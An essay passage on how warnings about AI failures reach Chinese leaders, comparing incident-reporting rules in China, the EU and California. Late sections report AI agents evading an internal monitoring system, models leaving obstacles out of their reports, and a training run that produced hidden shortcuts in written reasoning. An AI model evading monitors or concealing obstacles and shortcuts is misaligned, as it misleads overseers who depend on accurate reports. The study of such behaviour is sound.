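In February 2025 the party and government also published a revised national emergency plan that names AI safety among the risks to prepare for. Under such plans, local governments and ministries report an emergency to the level above, and the authorities release information to the public. The plan may well speed up the response to an AI disaster. It would be less useful to the engineer, who has found a worrying pattern but can't point to an emergency.

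### Experts who can reach the leadership

An engineer with no official route might confide in a former professor. Chinese academics often advise senior leaders, and some of the best-connected worry about AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the group behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. The group includes Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. The association lists an address and phone number at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

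Singer and colleagues think a 2025 speech by Xi shows that the group's ideas may be reaching the leadership. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could risk "losing control" of AI if governments were slow to regulate it, according to the OECD's summary of press coverage, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*. An expert who brought the premier evidence of a dangerous model would not have to explain from scratch why it mattered.

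But professors can pass on a general argument about AI to a minister more easily than news of a particular fault. They can read the published research, but they would not know what an agent had done inside a company unless the company or one of its staff told them. The association doesn't appear to test models, and its main job is to represent China abroad. Some of its member institutions do run tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality is sometimes unclear.

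Company founders can have even better access. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li Qiang and Xi. Liang could presumably have raised a safety problem in person, but doing so would have taken courage. The invitations followed a national triumph, and the leadership's immediate priority was to use AI for economic growth.

### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

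The best-documented Chinese case of deaths involving an automated system is the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 electric car on a motorway in Anhui province. The car hit a concrete barrier late on 29 March 2025, and three university students died. Relatives posted about the crash online, and pictures of the burnt-out car spread quickly.

On 1 April Xiaomi published data from the car. The car had been steering itself under the driver's supervision, at 116 kilometres an hour, as it approached a lane closed for roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds after that, at roughly 97 kilometres an hour.

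Officials had this information before the public did. Xiaomi said it had given the data to the police on 31 March. The police would have known about a crash with three deaths even if nobody had posted about it, but they needed the company's data to tell how much of the driving the software had done. Publishing the data showed other owners that the warning might leave them only a few seconds to react at motorway speed.

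On 16 April the industry ministry summoned about 60 car industry representatives. In its public summary, the ministry told carmakers to test their driver-assistance systems properly, explain the limits clearly and stop exaggerating. A transcript that reached journalists was more specific and included a ban on calling such systems "autonomous driving" in advertisements and on testing unfinished features on customers. In September the ministry published a draft safety standard for driver assistance. That month Xiaomi also recalled 116,887 cars for a software update, and the market regulator said in a public notice that the system might not adequately recognise or handle some extreme situations.

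Public anger probably hurried the regulators, but they had already begun to act. The industry ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice tightening control of driver-assistance systems in February, a month before the crash, and the April meeting was partly about carrying it out. The relatives' posts do seem to be why Xiaomi explained itself within three days. By the time of the recall, almost six months after the crash, the authorities had still not published a finding on its cause.

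The case also shows that cybersecurity reporting is a poor fit for some AI failures. The car's network was working and no data had leaked, so the cyberspace office had little to record. Police and the market regulator handled the crash because it involved a car, but no equivalent of the traffic police would handle a failure by an AI agent that drafts hospital reports.

### What Europe and California require

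Rules for reporting AI incidents are new everywhere. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with incident-reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. They compare incident-reporting systems on seven points, including each system's purpose and what happens after a report arrives.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for these developers, sets out how to comply. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, and the deadline for a death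 is ten days.

Article 73 of the act places a separate reporting duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medical devices and hiring. This duty is of little use yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the companies must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The table uses Wei and Heim's seven points and adds a row for deadlines.

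| | China's incident measures | EU duty for the most powerful models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limiting damage and holding operators responsible | Supervising developers and correcting faults | Alerting the state to catastrophic risks |
| Who reports to whom | Network operators to cyberspace offices, sector agencies or police | Developers to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public |
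| Type of incident | Mainly security failures and outages | Safety, security and rights | Safety and security |
| Stage of harm | Harm has happened | Harm has happened | Mostly after harm, but also some deception by models |
| Compulsory? | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Is the reporter anonymous? | Not the operator | Not the developer | Not the developer |
| What happens next | Investigation and possible penalties | Possible orders to correct the fault, and fines | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
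| Deadline | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger |

China's deadlines are by far the shortest. A regulator that hears of an incident within hours has a better chance of stopping it before it spreads further. But a company may need days to work out that its model behaved strangely, and a report filed within four hours is unlikely to explain why.

SB 53 requires one kind of warning that China's measures don't. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hospital agent probably wouldn't qualify, because hiding clerical errors poses little risk of catastrophe, but the same behaviour in a more powerful model might.

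All three systems send reports to an authority that can impose penalties or refer the matter to one that does. Wei and Heim think this makes it harder to learn from mistakes, because people who fear a fine are less willing to describe what went wrong. They regard NASA's confidential aviation reporting as the gold standard, since NASA doesn't regulate airlines. They also suggest running several systems side by side, with one for learning and another for assigning blame.

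### What surrounds the confidential reports

SB 53 exempts the reports that AI companies file from California's public records law, so Californians can't simply ask to read them, and the first anonymised summary isn't due until January 2027. A Californian official who receives a report and does nothing could therefore keep it quiet for some time, much as a Chinese official could. The EU's authorities must also protect confidential information. The larger difference from China is in the other ways the public might find out.

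Assisted driving gives the closest comparison with the Xiaomi case. Since 2021 American carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving these systems to the federal road safety agency, which publishes the data, though companies can ask it to withhold some details. Lawsuits can reveal more. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. An expert hired by the victims' lawyers had recovered data from the car that Tesla had said it could not find. But court cases are slow, and the Florida verdict came six years after the crash, while Xiaomi published its data in three days.

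SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires the biggest developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer at one of these companies who finds a worrying problem can therefore report it elsewhere if a manager ignores it.

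California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The EU's code asks for public summaries where needed, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reflects this requirement in its sample company policy. Some companies disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, published reports on misuse of its models in March and August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Chinese developers and laboratories also publish safety research, so outsiders don't depend entirely on what Chinese officials choose to tell them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a long assessment of dangerous capabilities in leading models.

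American companies also have a closed channel. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities that could endanger national security or public safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, which begins when something specific has happened. Like the American nuclear industry's confidential institute, the channel carries warnings to people running similar equipment. The Future of Life Institute names no Chinese company among the signatories, so a Chinese laboratory with the same problem as an American one would need to hear about it some other way.

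Outside evaluators can sometimes publish what they find inside a company. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its own AI agents that July. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the monitoring system with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the testing began. The gaps became public without anyone having to be harmed first, and other developers could read the report and check their own systems. But this depended on OpenAI agreeing to let the researchers in, which the law did not require.

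## Would a warning about an AI system get through?

No internal reference report about an AI failure is publicly known. Any answer is therefore an inference from how China's leaders treat AI, how closed channels handled other failures, and what has happened since officials began using AI to write their reports.

### Reasons to expect that it would

China's leaders regard AI as a matter of national power and security. Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) notes that their current five-year plan lists it first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Rules from 2022 and 2023 give the authorities access to a model's training data and to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Soviet leaders had to rely on the Chernobyl reactor's designers for information about its control rods, whereas a Chinese regulator could in principle test a suspect model itself. Remler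 thinks these rules exist mainly for political control, so the regulator's staff may be better at finding forbidden opinions than other faults.

Some scientists can reach top leaders directly. The scientists who wrote the 863 letter received a reply within two days, and the AI experts whom Singer and colleagues describe also have ties to senior officials.

China's leaders can act quickly once they are convinced. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) criticizes how China governs AI but acknowledges that Beijing can move fast against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. The government also blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus on national security grounds, and stopped Manus executives from leaving the country while it investigated. An engineer with evidence that a model is dangerous would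 need to persuade only a few leaders, and the model's developer would have little chance of resisting them.

Secrecy is an advantage when attackers could exploit a fault. For example, black and white stickers on a stop sign can prevent a self-driving car from recognising it. If police cameras had a similar weakness, publishing it would help anyone hiding from the police until engineers had fixed it. Officials would also want to know about it, because a fault that lets people escape the police hurts the state. Closed channels probably work well for such warnings, but they may work less well for faults that harm citizens without inconveniencing officials.

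### Accidents that nobody remembers

The best-known argument that China is especially prone to AI disasters is Drexel and Kelley's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They begin by contrasting how the United States and China respond to accidents. When a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, the news spread and legislators began working on new safety rules. In China, they argue, the Communist Party restricts news of accidents to protect itself from criticism. As a result, they say, the public can't demand changes it doesn't know are needed, companies face few consequences for their mistakes, and people come to think that new technology has few drawbacks. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia".

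They add two other dangers. The first is that a country trying to overtake a rival tends to take more risks than the one in front, and China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The second is that officials hide what goes wrong. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were promoted even after this became known.

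If Drexel and Kelley are right about memory, honest reporting channels would solve only part of the problem. An engineer who has never heard of a similar accident may not look for the fault, and so would have no warning to send.

Surveys support part of this. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Yaqiu Wang cites a later KPMG survey of 47 countries that put the figures at 69% in China and 35% in the United States. But censorship may not be the main reason for the difference. Drexel and Kelley themselves note that China escaped poverty while its technology was advancing rapidly, which would make people optimistic even with a free press. And people who are optimistic about AI may still test it carefully.

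Their claim that reforms after the Wenzhou train collision had only a limited effect on public safety is harder to accept, because China's high-speed trains have had a good record since. Engineers can also learn from failures whose details are kept from the public. After the Banqiao dam failed, the water ministry raised its flood standards while the death toll was still secret.

Closed channels may be worse at preserving lessons from AI accidents than from dam failures. A single ministry oversaw China's large dams and could keep the lessons of one failure for decades. AI is developed by many competing companies, most of them young, which replace their models every few months. A company that has an accident has no obvious reason to tell its competitors. These conditions suggest that the argument about forgotten accidents is stronger for AI than for railways, though this is an inference.

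Drexel and Kelley expected readers to object that China regulates AI quite strictly and that it trails the United States. They replied that the rules mostly keep companies obedient, and that people can bring out dangerous abilities by modifying somebody else's model. The objection that China trails has become weaker since they wrote. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems, and cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. Anyone can download and test those models, so a warning about them doesn't have to go through a Chinese channel. Outsiders can't download or test a system that runs only on police computers.

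In Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says that Chinese whistleblowers have "essentially no protections" and little effect, so many may keep quiet. China's newer cybersecurity rules do offer lighter penalties to people who report an incident promptly. These rules would be less help to an engineer who thinks a popular product is unsafe but has no incident to report.

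*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a follow-up CNAS report by Drexel and Caleb Withers, again concludes that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to begin in China. Several of the general dangers it lists, including commercial pressure and weak safety cultures, also exist in the United States.

### A ruler who hears his own opinions

AI can also distort what rulers know about everything else. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) compares governments to machine-learning programs, which make a guess, check the result and adjust. Voters, opposition parties and journalists tell a democratic government when it has guessed badly. An autocrat has silenced most of these people, so a program that is supposed to measure public opinion without the risk of an election is very attractive.

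But somebody has to choose the program's data and decide what it should look for. In an autocracy those choices will tend to follow the leader's beliefs, so the statistics the leader receives will repeat those beliefs.

Suppose the police train a program on arrest records to find likely dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, the program will flag more people from that group. The police then arrest more of them and add those arrests to the training data. The program appears to be improving, although it may only be repeating the police's original suspicions. Unlike in Putkaradze's model of deception, no adviser has to lie for this to happen.

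Programs in democracies have the same fault. Amazon once trained a recruitment program on its recruiters' past decisions, and the program discriminated against women. Farrell and colleagues argue that people in a democracy can at least see such a bias and protest, whereas in an autocracy the officials and the program may have the same biases, with nobody able to contradict them.

The essay argues from examples and doesn't measure how much worse autocracies do. Its main Chinese example is also mixed evidence. Xi presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, but some officials had met their targets by moving poor villagers into city flats, where they became poor again. Xi later acknowledged flaws in the campaign and doubted whether uniform numerical targets were a good idea, so he did find out that the numbers were misleading.

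A biased program might also be better than the people it replaces. Staff at J. Prefecture's propaganda department, working without AI, passed on only 22% of the complaints about the prefecture's own government.

### A censor that deletes the wrong posts

AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, according to The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025). A hypothetical case shows how this could keep a warning from reaching officials. A city's censorship system also writes a daily digest of public opinion for officials. After an update, the system starts treating complaints about foul-smelling tap water as rumours and deletes them. The digest draws on the remaining posts, so it reports no unusual complaints that week.

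Someone has to notice the failure before anyone can report it. If the system had started letting through insults to Xi, officials would probably have known within hours. But when it deletes too many posts, only the people who wrote them are upset, and they can't tell a malfunction from a policy. A technician at the company that supplies the system has the best chance of noticing, but only if they read some of the deleted posts.

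Residents could say publicly that something is wrong, but they would be taking a risk. In August 2026 Chinese police publicised 14 cases of online rumours that had harmed businesses (Xinhua, *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses*, 2026). They said one man in Yangzhou had invented a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a street cleaner. If he did, the police did not suppress a true warning. But because the eight people accused of spreading rumours in Wuhan turned out to be doctors, someone who saw a real accident and had no video of it might well keep quiet after reading about the Yangzhou case.

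Understanding the fault is partly a technical job and not a very hard one, since a technician can run the old and new versions on the same posts and see what changed. Establishing that the change is a mistake is more awkward. Everyone agrees that a reactor should not explode, but here somebody has to say which complaints the censor should have left alone, and few officials would want to be on record asking for more complaints to be let through.

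The technician may then find that nobody wants a written report. The supplier wants to keep its contract and could quietly repair the system, which would help this city but not other cities that use the same software. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents probably wouldn't require a report either, because the network is still working.

If a report exists, the city's propaganda department has to send it to the province. The department can blame the supplier, so this should be easier than reporting its own leaders' misconduct. However, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) tell cities to follow their province's requirements when adopting AI models, and counties, in principle, to use the same models as the government above them. If censorship systems follow the same pattern, the city would be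 telling the province that the province had chosen a faulty model. But a province that accepted the warning could repair every city's system at once.

Acting on the warning is the easiest part, because an official can order the supplier to restore the old version, which costs almost nothing compared with closing a nuclear power station. Acting becomes difficult only if someone powerful wanted the update, for example to limit online discussion before a party congress.

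A fault in a police system might be easier to notice. If the software confuses two men and police arrest the wrong one, he may be able to prove that he was somewhere else. But he has to convince officers who trust the software, and The Strategist reports that AI also helps draft indictments and prison sentences.

### Some illustrative odds

Suppose each of the five steps (noticing, understanding, writing, forwarding and acting) succeeds 80% of the time, whatever happened at the others. The chance that a warning gets all the way through is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times:

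0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of warnings fail, even though each person along the way does the right thing four times out of five.

A warning is more likely to get through if several channels can carry it. Suppose the supplier, a Xinhua reporter and a party inspection team each have an independent 33% chance of getting it through. The chance that all three fail is 0.67³, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

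But some obstacles block every channel at once. For instance, the faulty system might be a leader's favourite project, so nobody dares to criticise it. If that happens half the time, the chance that a warning gets through falls from 70% to 35%.

The channels may also depend on the same person. If the reporter and the inspectors can learn of the fault only from the technician, neither can pass on a warning when the technician doesn't notice or understand it. The table shows how these assumptions change the odds that a warning gets through.

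| Channels | Chance with no political block | Chance if a block stops everything half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 16% |
| Three, relying on one person to notice and understand the fault | 57% | 28% |
| Three, fully independent | 70% | 35% |
| Ten, fully independent | 98% | 49% |

With the block in place, adding channels cannot raise the chance of a warning getting through above 50%. A government that wants more warnings would then do more by making a subject safe to discuss than by setting up another hotline.

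The 80% and the 50% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for AI. They could easily be worse. Complaints about J. Prefecture's own government were forwarded only 22% of the time. If warnings about AI were forwarded at that rate and the other four steps still succeeded 80% of the time, a single channel would deliver a warning 9% of the time. The real figures could also be better, because a persistent engineer can try again.

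Whether politics would block a warning probably depends a great deal on the type of AI system. Yaqiu Wang notes that people in China can discuss AI scams and job losses, and that many discussed a court ruling against a company that had dismissed a worker whose job AI had taken over. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned about mass surveillance and a planned national internet ID, but the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

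Lao was objecting to surveillance itself, and in public. An internal report that a surveillance system keeps identifying the wrong people might be better received, because it would help the police do their work. Even so, people are likely to be more cautious about criticising a police or censorship system than about criticising a car.

### Officials who let AI write their reports

Closed channels are changing as officials start to use AI. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, local governments began telling their staff to use its model. Officials in Laibin, in southern China, were told to use AI for analysis, problem-solving and help with decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). In Shenzhen's Futian district, preparing customised documents now takes minutes instead of five days, according to district figures reported by Sixth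 Tone, a Shanghai news site. The city of Xiamen has published a list of more than 100 possible uses, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most are harmless, such as finding mistakes in paperwork, but some involve surveillance.

The Cyberspace Administration's guidelines encourage departments to use AI for drafting documents, judging policies from public feedback, and giving early warning of disasters. This could improve reporting, because software can process every complaint a city receives, and sensors on gas pipes can send warnings without relying on officials who might withhold bad news to protect their careers. A province that ran the software itself could see all of J. Prefecture's complaints, not just the ones the prefecture chose to send.

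Automated auditing could also strengthen whoever controls the software. Cowhig (2026) introduces his translation of a Chinese article on using AI against corruption. He thinks such auditing may favour central control, but that the results always depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as suspicious.

Early evidence from local government is not encouraging. *想用AI省事，结果差点翻车* (2026), an article in the newspaper *Huashang Bao*, describes a county official it calls Song Ping, whose superiors wanted a report on problems in a local industry to help them draft new rules. Song asked an AI tool for four real local examples, and it produced them with names, places and figures. When he checked them before sending the report, he found that two were old stories from a neighbouring county that the tool had attributed to local companies, and two involved companies that did not appear in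 the business register. He spent all night rewriting the report.

Other reports have been passed to higher offices unchecked. The China Democratic League, one of the small parties that operate under the Communist Party's leadership, collects reports for officials on public concerns. Its Henan branch received 261 in July 2026 and used 97, according to The Paper's *民盟河南省委会通报：收到的一些社情民意信息存在明显AI生成痕迹* (2026). The branch didn't say how many reports contained examples and data that AI had made up, but it complained that some did and that the offices concerned had passed them on without checking.

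This is a documented AI failure inside the system that supplies officials with information. The branch caught at least some of the false reports and announced the problem publicly. The story soon appeared in an international database of AI incidents as the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Undermines Public Opinion Reports in Henan* (2026), with a summary written by AI.

Less careful reviewers will let such reports through. A commentary in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, *社情民意信息岂能由AI生成？* (2026), warns that false reports passed from level to level can mislead leaders, while generic advice buries the public's real complaints. It blames offices that judge their staff by how many reports they send.

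Some of the false information is deliberate. *警惕患上“AI依赖症”* (2026), a commentary in the *Quzhou Daily*, describes local offices that used AI to invent figures for the public services they had provided. It suggests asking whether these officials' targets are reasonable. Officials invented figures long before AI, as the harvest reports of 1958 show, but AI makes it much quicker to write a detailed and plausible report around them. Some places have made the use of AI at work a performance target.

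Song thinks provincial and city offices are more careful than townships because party inspectors check whether their documents are accurate. If he is right, inspections already give officials some reason to keep AI fabrications out of their reports.

### What an AI summary may leave out

Song could look up the invented companies in a register, but an omission is harder to catch because it leaves the reader nothing to look up.

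AI models sometimes fail to report problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

Google described a more surprising case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty made the written reasoning look better but less informative. Rulers get much the same result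 when they punish people for reporting bad news, although the training run did not involve fear.

Both findings come from American companies' tests, and the models Chinese officials use may not behave the same way. But according to Yaqiu Wang, tests have found that major Chinese models systematically limit what they say about subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi. In its guidelines, the Cyberspace Administration also tells departments to control what goes into government models and what comes out. A model summarizing complaints could therefore leave out one that mentions a forbidden subject, without any official deciding to hide it. This is an inference, and no study has yet measured the effect.

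The technician's report about the tap water might have the same problem. A busy provincial office could summarise its incoming reports with AI, perhaps the same model that the technician reported as faulty.

An AI summary is easier to check than a human one in one respect. An auditor can give the model the same set of complaints twice, changing only the person accused in one of them from a village official to the city's party secretary, and see whether that complaint still appears in the summary. Nobody could have tried that on J. Prefecture's propaganda department without its staff noticing. But someone has to order the test, and the city's party secretary is unlikely to.

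The guidelines recommend human review and comparing the answers of several models. A human reviewer who read all the original complaints would find the omissions, but this reading could take as long as writing the summary by hand. Comparing models helps only if they have different faults. Models trained on similar data and under the same political rules may all omit the same things, as Putkaradze's ten advisers did.

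### Could the ruler check the warning?

Suppose the warning about the tap water does reach a provincial leader. According to the digest, the city is quiet, but a technician the leader has never met says the digest is wrong. The leader can't find out which is right by reading more digests.

The leader could have someone read a random sample of deleted posts, assuming the system keeps them. This works if the problem is common. If one deleted post in 100 is about the water, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten of them. If only one in 10,000 is, the sample has about a 90% chance of containing none. Searching for words like "water" would work better, but the leader has to know what to search for. The leader could learn that from the technician's warning, so even a vague report can be useful if it shows a reader where to look.

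Physical failures usually leave evidence that doesn't depend on the AI system, such as a dirty river or a full hospital ward. A leader who already doubts the digest can send a chemist to test the water and find out the truth in a day.

A warning that the system is hiding what people think is much harder to check. Opinion polls may not help, since frightened people will give safe answers, as the Bulgarian pollsters knew. The leader could switch off censorship in one district for a week and see what residents write. But residents would also see what their neighbours write, and might discover how many were equally angry. Censorship exists partly to prevent that, so the leader would have to give up some of the protection it provides to run the best test of the system.

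Checking may also become harder the longer officials rely on AI. *Catalyzing Crisis* warns that building AI into complex systems can lead people to trust a machine over their own judgement (automation bias) and to lose skills. There are early signs of skill loss in Chinese offices. One township official told *Huashang Bao* that using AI had become a bad habit, and that without it people felt unable to write anything. If the staff who used to read complaints by hand have moved on or lost the skill, the leader can't check the software's reading against theirs.

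The leader would also have to choose whom to ask. The propaganda department and the supplier know the system best, but both would be judging their own work, as the Soviet power ministry did when it vouched for Chernobyl. Party inspectors can demand the records but probably lack the training to understand them. Researchers at a state laboratory could understand them but would need permission to see a secret system. No technical obstacle would stop a leader from putting inspectors and researchers on the same team.

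A leader should want to know if a censorship system is hiding growing public anger, because that anger could threaten the leader's rule, as Ceauşescu found when the crowd turned on him during his last speech. But the leader has to suspect the system first, and a faulty digest that shows a contented public gives little cause for suspicion.
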